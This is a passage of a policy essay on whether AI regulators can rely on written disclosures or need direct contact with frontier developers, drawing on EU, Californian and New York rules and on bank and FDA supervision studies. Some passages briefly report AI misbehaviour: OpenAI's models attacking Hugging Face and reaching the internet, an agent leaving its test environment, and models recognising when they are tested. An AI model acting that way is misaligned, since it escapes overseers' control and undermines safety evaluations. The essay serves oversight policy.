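The company still sets its own risk tiers and its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, according to Kwon and Casper. It must update the report when its earlier justification has been "materially undermined", but it also judges when that has happened. Signatories must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

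American states ask for less detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have very similar wording on most of what developers must file. Kwon and Casper compared the laws' main differences and similarities in January 2026, shortly after New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Registration of large developers | None | With a state office, renewed every two years |
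| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | For some employees | None |

Companies will have to report incidents to New York within three days, compared with 15 for California, which should give New York's officials earlier warning. But after three days a company will often not know what happened, so officials will need to follow up. The quarterly schedule is also flexible, because a company can propose a different reasonable schedule to California's Office of Emergency Services.

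The main weakness of both laws is that officials receive summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law requires companies to send evaluation data, details of their methods or raw incident logs. Neither gives officials an independent way to check the summaries. An official in Sacramento who reads that internal use poses a low risk cannot see which tests the company ran or how often they failed.

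In SB 315, Illinois legislators considered audits as a way to check disclosures. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor may examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework would pass a company that carefully followed a vague one. An auditor who can see the evaluation data and talk to the testers might notice that a summary was too optimistic.

### The Commission's first questions

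The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Both the date and the title come from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Henna Virkkunen had confirmed by 26 August that the Commission had used the power that week, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

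The sources also disagree about how many companies received which questions. "More than 30" is almost certainly the total for the safety and copyright questions combined. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had written to more than 30 companies across two areas, as quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Virkkunen later gave a matching breakdown, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She said about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Euractiv and Mondaq, however, both describe more than 30 recipients of the copyright questions alone.

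The safety questions covered how companies protect their computers and buildings to stop people or an AI system from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent the questions with guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

These questions are sensible because a company can give a definite answer to each, and most answers should be checkable. For example, an evaluator can confirm how much access she had. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them over the previous months.

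The Commission did not publish the names of the recipients, who were in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). At first Regnier would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. In October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that both were, along with several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

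Outsiders know very little about the replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, and stresses that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. The Commission has not said how many replies were complete or what it learned from them.

None of the public descriptions of the AI Office's August questions mentions a count of incidents. By 6 November the office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had. If it did not ask for a count in August, the companies could have answered every question fully without giving one.

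It is also unclear when the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a "simple" request. According to Euractiv, the Commission must send another request first. The text of the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and doesn't mention a second one. No company has yet tested this in public. Under the European Commission's text of Article 91, a company that answers through its lawyers remains fully responsible for what they write.

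The AI Office has few people to check the answers. According to Agence Europe, about 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety, including those who talk to companies and would handle any tests of their models. The office can get some help from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can ask the Commission to request information they need for their work.

People outside the AI Office can also contradict what a company has written. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the whistleblower tool and a separate channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Such a business could notice that the model doesn't behave as documented, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint from one can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. But these businesses can only see models that the developer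 sells or gives away.

### Models the regulator has not heard of

Suppose a company has a model that only its own researchers use, and staff assess it in January. In February they train it further on the company's code every day, give it new tools and connect it to other models. By March the model might be able to do much more, but the company has not had to report anything because it decided that each change was too small to count. Kwon and Casper use a similar example to make this point.

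If an official writes to the company in March and asks for the evaluation results of its newest model on the market, the company could give a complete and accurate answer that leaves out any newer model it hasn't released. The Commission couldn't fine the company for a misleading reply, and the official would have no reason to think anything was missing.

Filings don't reliably cover models that a company uses only internally. The Code requires a Model Report when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the general safety framework, and an incident report if something goes seriously wrong. They also argue that most internal models would still fall under the AI Act. A recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's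 own use. On that reading, the company would presumably owe a Model Report as well, but nobody has yet tested the argument in court.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with internal use more directly. Large developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and officials should learn something about the risks from the quarterly summaries. But neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. In the example, an official would probably learn in March that the company had assessed its internal use, but not that the model had changed nearly every day.

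The AI Office could learn more by asking a company to list every model its staff use for research, with the computing power that went into each one, the date it was last changed, and what it is allowed to do without a person's approval. An official could request this list without already knowing that a particular model exists. The request would also be specific enough for Article 91, though a company might argue that models it uses only internally are outside the Act. If the company did reply, the official could ask for the evaluation results of anything surprising on the list.

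The company would still decide what counts as a separate model. Kwon and Casper note that staff can copy one assessed system and adapt each copy for a different purpose, so one entry on the list might cover a dozen versions with different abilities. The official also has to know which companies to write to. OpenAI and Google are easy to identify because they already sell models in Europe. New York's register should reveal some others, but only those that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A company elsewhere that has released nothing would not receive the letter.

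## Can written disclosures replace direct contact?

An official can't write to a company she has never heard of or meet its engineers, so the choice between written disclosure and direct contact matters only for companies she already knows about. For these, a government could rely on written disclosure alone and greatly improve it with stricter duties, raw test data and larger fines. Direct contact should be compared with that improved version, because the vague documents many developers publish today partly reflect weak laws.

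### The case for relying on documents

An official who sends ten developers the same written question can compare their answers directly. If one developer gives outside testers two weeks with a model and the others give five days, she will see the difference at once. If she talks to each developer instead, the conversations will probably cover different topics, and she may forget to ask one developer what she asked the rest.

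Written answers also remain available after an official changes jobs. Her successor or a court can compare what a company claimed in March with what happened in June. In the EU, a company can be fined for misleading officials in a formal answer, but not for misleading them in the dialogue beforehand.

Published documents reach academics, journalists and rival engineers, some of whom know more than the officials do, while a conversation reaches only the people in the room. Documents also take less staff time. If a regulator met weekly with each of 30 companies, and two officials each spent half a day preparing for, attending and writing up each meeting, the work would take 30 working days a week. That is six full-time staff, not counting the time needed to check the companies' answers.

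Written disclosures also leave less room for private influence. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most technology-specific legislation, partly because he expects the largest technology companies to capture the process. He adds that agencies become less transparent when they govern through guidance and informal enforcement. Even people who disagree with him about legislation may worry that the public has nothing to examine when officials settle matters in conversation.

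### Four premises for direct contact

The argument that documents are not enough has four premises:

1. Some of the knowledge officials need is unwritten.
2. Officials cannot request what they do not know exists.
3. The people who write disclosures choose what to include.
4. Follow-up questions in a live exchange correct these faults.

Unwritten knowledge includes a tester's sense that a model can do more than it has shown. How much a regulator needs to hear from developers' staff depends a good deal on whether it has hired people with that sense. If it has, and it can get the model, it may be able to learn what the model can do by testing it for another month. The British institute already employs such people. This approach is less practical for the AI Office, which can demand access to a model but has far fewer people who would know what to try.

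Regulators can't ask for records they don't know exist. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report anything a regulator would reasonably want to know, much as company law requires listed companies to tell investors about information that could move their share price. But the company then decides what is relevant, and it can't report what none of its staff have noticed. Talking to staff doesn't solve this second problem, because an engineer who hasn't noticed that an agent left its test environment won't mention it in a meeting.

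The argument for direct contact is weakest on selection, because speakers also choose what to disclose. They can often do so more safely than writers, since there may be no record of what they say. A company that drafts its disclosures carefully will also choose carefully whom it sends to a meeting. An official can try to move the speaker off the prepared subject, but will rarely succeed without working knowledge of AI development. It would help more to let officials see the records from which the writer chose.

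Regulators can ask **follow-up questions** in writing, but the answers may come slowly. When Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about its incidents, the first reply took two weeks. At that pace, ten questions that each depend on the previous answer would take 20 weeks, while a conversation might cover them in an hour. A legal deadline of two working days per answer would cut this to four weeks, and each answer could serve as evidence. Live questions would still be much faster, which matters most during an incident.

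The four premises make a good case against relying on existing disclosures, but a weaker one against relying on a regulator's power to demand raw records, run its own tests and get quick written answers. Finding out whether conversation would add much to those powers requires looking at industries where regulators have used both.

### What banks did when supervisors moved away

In September 1983 the body that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved its office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas for better transport links. These associations, also called thrifts, take deposits and traditionally lend to home buyers. Instead of relocating, 37 of the 48 people in the body's supervision division resigned, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

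Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment because the thrifts' finances had not caused it. They compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those in the rest of the country, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. Thrifts in the district put more of their assets into commercial property, land development and other risky investments. The extra share averaged about 3.5 percentage points after adjusting for local conditions, and exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets at the time, so modest losses on these investments could wipe it out. Similar commercial banks in the same areas, which had a different supervisor, did not shift toward riskier investments in the same way.

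As the thrifts took more risk, they kept filing financial reports, and from 1984 they filed them quarterly instead of twice a year. But two supervisors could hardly have read the reports of 500 thrifts, so the resignations reduced the government's ability to read reports as well as to visit thrifts. A regulator with enough staff to read them might have done better with the same reports.

A second natural experiment, involving smaller changes, comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered American banks partly through field offices. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, used old internal telephone directories to trace three decades of office openings and closures. When a larger office lost business, the agency tended to close a small one nearby and merge the two. The researchers compared banks that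 lost their nearest office with other banks in the same metropolitan area.

Banks near an agency office that closed let their capital fall by about 3.7% relative to the others, largely by paying shareholders more. A fall of that size would take a bank with capital worth 9% of its assets to about 8.7%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), a summary by the same researchers, reports that dividends rose 10% more than at unaffected banks and that more of the affected banks failed two to three years later. When the agency opened an office, nearby banks increased their capital. State-chartered banks in the same places showed no effect from the closures.

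Gopalan and colleagues point out that headquarters could see every bank's capital in its regular reports, so a missing figure doesn't explain the result. They suggest that the reports did not fully capture how risky a bank's loans were. If so, headquarters could not judge from the reports whether a bank had enough capital, while a local supervisor who knew more about the risk could require it to hold extra.

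Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage also found in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* that banks took more risk after an office closed. These banks had larger loan losses and failed more often in the financial crisis of 2008–09. Nearby supervisors seem to have made banks recognise losses sooner and limited large payouts to shareholders. They also gave banks advice that improved their risk-adjusted returns, which is the clearest sign in these studies that conversation itself mattered.

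### What inspectors found in the files

Italian banks report their balance sheets and lending every month to the Bank of Italy, which also sends inspectors without warning to check those reports. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) studies inspections of small mutual banks between 2010 and 2017. Each year about 143 banks were eligible, and the central bank had enough staff to inspect around 77. A confidential computer program ranked the banks largely on factors such as location and organisation. The researchers argue that selection among eligible banks was therefore close to random, and they found no difference in earlier trends between the banks that were inspected and those that were not.

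Within three months of an inspection, banks classified about 3.6% more loans as bad and set aside 3.8% more money for losses. They also cut credit to failing firms by about 66% compared with eligible banks that were not inspected, and lent more to healthier firms. The monthly reports had evidently been too optimistic, which supports the premise about selection.

Passalacqua and colleagues say the inspectors' main advantage was access to files that banks did not have to submit, including loan applications, approval documents and emails with borrowers. Two of the five inspectors on a typical team came from the local office and knew the area's economy, which helped them judge the files. Inspectors could also order a bank to reclassify a loan, so some of the change came from banks following orders.

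After property prices came under pressure, European supervisors used desk reviews and on-site inspections to check whether large banks were prepared for losses on commercial property loans. In *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis compare 22 banks that had an on-site inspection, 15 that had a desk review and 44 that had neither. They look at the coverage ratio, which is the money a bank has set aside for losses divided by its bad loans.

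After an on-site inspection, the ratio was about 12 to 14 percentage points higher than at banks with neither kind of review, and the difference lasted at least two years. Desk reviews had an immediate effect that disappeared after two quarters, and their average effect over the whole period was too small to distinguish from zero. But supervisors also demanded many more changes after the inspections, issuing 297 measures (more than 13 per bank), compared with 76 (about five per bank) after the desk reviews. Jo and colleagues warn that supervisors chose the banks according to risk, so other differences between the banks may explain part of the result.

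### Records requests in place of factory inspections

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to replace inspections with documents in March 2020, when it postponed most visits to drug factories because of Covid-19. One set of monthly counts from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, shows 561 inspections between April and September 2019 and two in the same months of 2020.

RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA made more than 310 requests for manufacturers' records in place of routine inspections in the 2020 fiscal year, covering factories in 36 countries. It made over 130 more to support decisions on new drugs. The FDA also tested imported drugs and relied on inspections by foreign regulators. FDAnews' *GAO Issues New Report Warning FDA About Its COVID-19 Inspections Backlog* mentions video and other live exchanges with factory staff among the alternatives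 to inspection, so contact doesn't always require a visit.

*GAO criticizes FDA's current Inspections Approach* quotes the audit office's view that alternatives to on-site inspections, such as records requests, were "not a long-term or comprehensive substitute". According to FDLI's *FDA Drug Manufacturing Oversight During COVID-19* (2021), the FDA had vastly expanded its use of these alternatives and still could not avoid a backlog of mandatory inspections. The backlog is weaker evidence against documents than it seems, because records requests cannot clear a backlog of inspections that must take place on site. To find out whether records miss dangerous faults, someone would have to compare what records requests and on-site inspections found at the same factories.

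The FDA's choices after it could travel again are more informative. GAO reports that the agency kept using inspection reports from trusted foreign regulators but cut back its remote assessments of manufacturers' own information, which it now intends mostly for targeted use. It cut these back even though it was short of investigators and carried out 36% fewer inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019. Both methods give FDA staff documents to read, but the foreign reports come from independent inspectors who have visited the factory rather than from the manufacturer. The FDA's preference could partly be habit, and drug factories also have physical faults, such as dirty equipment, that matter much less at an AI developer.

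### Talking to staff, reading files and being watched

A supervisor who visits a bank talks to its staff, sees files the bank would not have sent her, and reminds the bank that it is being watched. Any of these could explain an effect of the visit, and none of the studies varied the conversations while keeping everything else the same.

There is good evidence that financial firms change their behavior when they are being watched. In early 1986, other districts sent 250 staff for an intensive six weeks to the region that the Dallas office supervised. The thrifts there stopped adding to their risky investments when the staff arrived, even though the staff knew nothing about them beyond what was on paper. Kandrac and Schlusche think the staff might have achieved more if they had known the thrifts better. Jo and colleagues report that some banks in Europe began to fix weaknesses right after the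 opening meeting of an inspection, before the inspectors had examined anything.

The Italian results mainly suggest that files matter. The evidence that conversation matters is thinner and partly contradictory. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that closing an American field office had a stronger effect when it lengthened the supervisors' drive to the bank. This could be because supervisors learned things in person, but a longer drive also means fewer visits of any kind. Gopalan and colleagues also found that banks with the longest ties to a closed office changed less, although they should have changed the most if supervisors' personal knowledge of a bank were what mattered.

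These studies therefore make a strong case against letting companies report on themselves without follow-up, but they give little reason to think that conversation in particular was missing. They may understate the value of conversation for frontier AI, because bank supervisors already know what a bad loan looks like, while many officials are still learning to read an AI evaluation. None of the studies measured what supervisors learned about the industry in general.

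A regulator could test what interviews add to written disclosures without much effort. Its staff would read everything a developer had sent about an evaluation and write down their conclusions, then interview the engineer who ran it and record what changed. After 20 evaluations, they would know how often an interview had changed a conclusion and whether a better document could have led to the same change.

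### Inside and outside accounts of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a report on how its models had attacked Hugging Face the month before. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own reports the same day.

The outside investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which suggests that they relied heavily on records. If so, much of their contribution was to make a second selection from OpenAI's records, with less reason than the company to leave out something embarrassing. A regulator with the right to demand those records could do the same without interviewing anyone.

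Outsiders will find it harder to tell what OpenAI's staff contributed. An employee can point an investigator to the one relevant log among a hundred, and the investigator will then cite the log rather than the employee. A finding that seems to come entirely from records may therefore depend on a conversation with an employee.

Different questions about the attack also need different sources. Investigators can establish from a log when a model first reached the internet. Someone has to run another model in a similar test to find out whether it would do the same. Only the people on duty can explain why they did or did not stop it. A regulator that commissions the next investigation of this kind should have the investigators note which record, test or person first led them to each finding. Readers could then see how much of the report depended on access to staff.

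### Partial substitutes

Better templates can prevent omissions that somebody has foreseen. A form could require the company to state how many set-ups the testers tried, as Collins suggested for physics experiments, and which tests it ran but left out of its report. Templates are also good for deciding whom to question. Before the European desk reviews, supervisors collected comparable data from 32 banks to find outliers, gaps and inconsistencies, and then examined 15 of the banks in depth.

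But a form covers only what its writers knew to ask about. One written before models began to recognise when they were being tested would have no field for that, and every company could complete it honestly without mentioning the problem. The form's writers therefore have to keep talking to people who run evaluations, though not necessarily at every company that fills it in.

**Recorded written questions** combine some of the speed of a conversation with the reliability of a document. An official could post a question about a test on a secure system, and the engineer who ran the test would have two working days to answer under her own name. The official could then follow up in the same thread. Officials could also ask several companies the same question and share the general lessons among themselves without revealing any company's secrets.

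The company's lawyers would probably review the answers, so officials would miss the unguarded remarks and hesitations that prompt further questions. They might also get answers that are accurate but too narrow to be useful. A rule that the engineer must answer in her own words would be hard to enforce. It would be easier to have her join a short recorded call whenever two written answers in a row fail to settle a question.

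**Independent testing** lets officials check a company's claims about a model without trusting whoever wrote them. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, but give low confidence that they have found the most a model can do. If they show something worrying, testers spend another week or two on tailored work. The most thorough level uses outside specialists and can take several weeks.

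AISI did not think the science was mature enough for independent tests to certify that a model is safe. It also said it was far from able to claim that its testers could draw out everything a skilled and determined attacker could. Developers' staff can help by telling testers which prompts and tools have worked best, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they explained their safeguards. Tests also can't cover a model the regulator has not received, or show why a company decided to release a model.

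AI tools that read documents would help most with the shortage of readers. Suppose ten developers each send 10,000 pages a quarter and an official can read 200 pages a day. Reading everything once would take 500 working days, or about eight people working full time. Software could read the pages much faster and mark places where a summary doesn't match the test data or where a company has changed a definition without saying so.

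Bank supervisors have some experience with such tools. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied supervisory actions that began with software at Brazil's central bank. Banks responded by revealing inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported, and they lent less to weaker borrowers. But loan data are much more standardised than accounts of AI evaluations. The investigators at OpenAI also found their AI agents' judgement weaker than a person's, so officials should use such tools to find passages worth reading, not to interpret them. A regulator should also not rely only on a developer's own model to check that developer's documents.

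These tools could make selective disclosure harder to hide, because a company would have to keep its story consistent across thousands of pages. But they can't find what nobody recorded, and companies that expect software to search their files may write less down.

### Which knowledge still requires a conversation

Good written disclosure can replace most direct contact for learning facts about particular models. This requires a law that lets officials demand raw records as well as summaries, and enough staff or software to read them. Officials should also be able to test the model and visit the company if the records don't make sense. A short conversation at the start is useful for learning which records to ask for. After that, the log is usually better evidence of what happened than an engineer's memory.

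Current practice is much harder to learn from disclosures. Good documents help people who already know how evaluations work, but they won't teach a newcomer to tell whether a low score reflects a weak test or a weak model. Officials can learn this from former staff of developers, private evaluators or colleagues who run tests themselves, so they don't have to learn it from the company they are questioning. A regulator with a dozen such people can rely on documents far more than one with none, but those people still need regular contact with current practitioners.

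**Warning of what is coming** depends most on direct contact with developers. Companies put some plans in writing, including chip budgets, training schedules and internal forecasts, and a regulator could request these every quarter. But one surprising result may change a researcher's mind about what the next model will be able to do, weeks before anyone revises a plan. Officials could hear about such changes in a monthly call with a few researchers at each leading developer. They should treat what they hear as a lead to check, since researchers can be wrong and companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down their progress. If a researcher says that a training run is going unusually well, officials can request its latest test results and arrange for government testers to see the model early.
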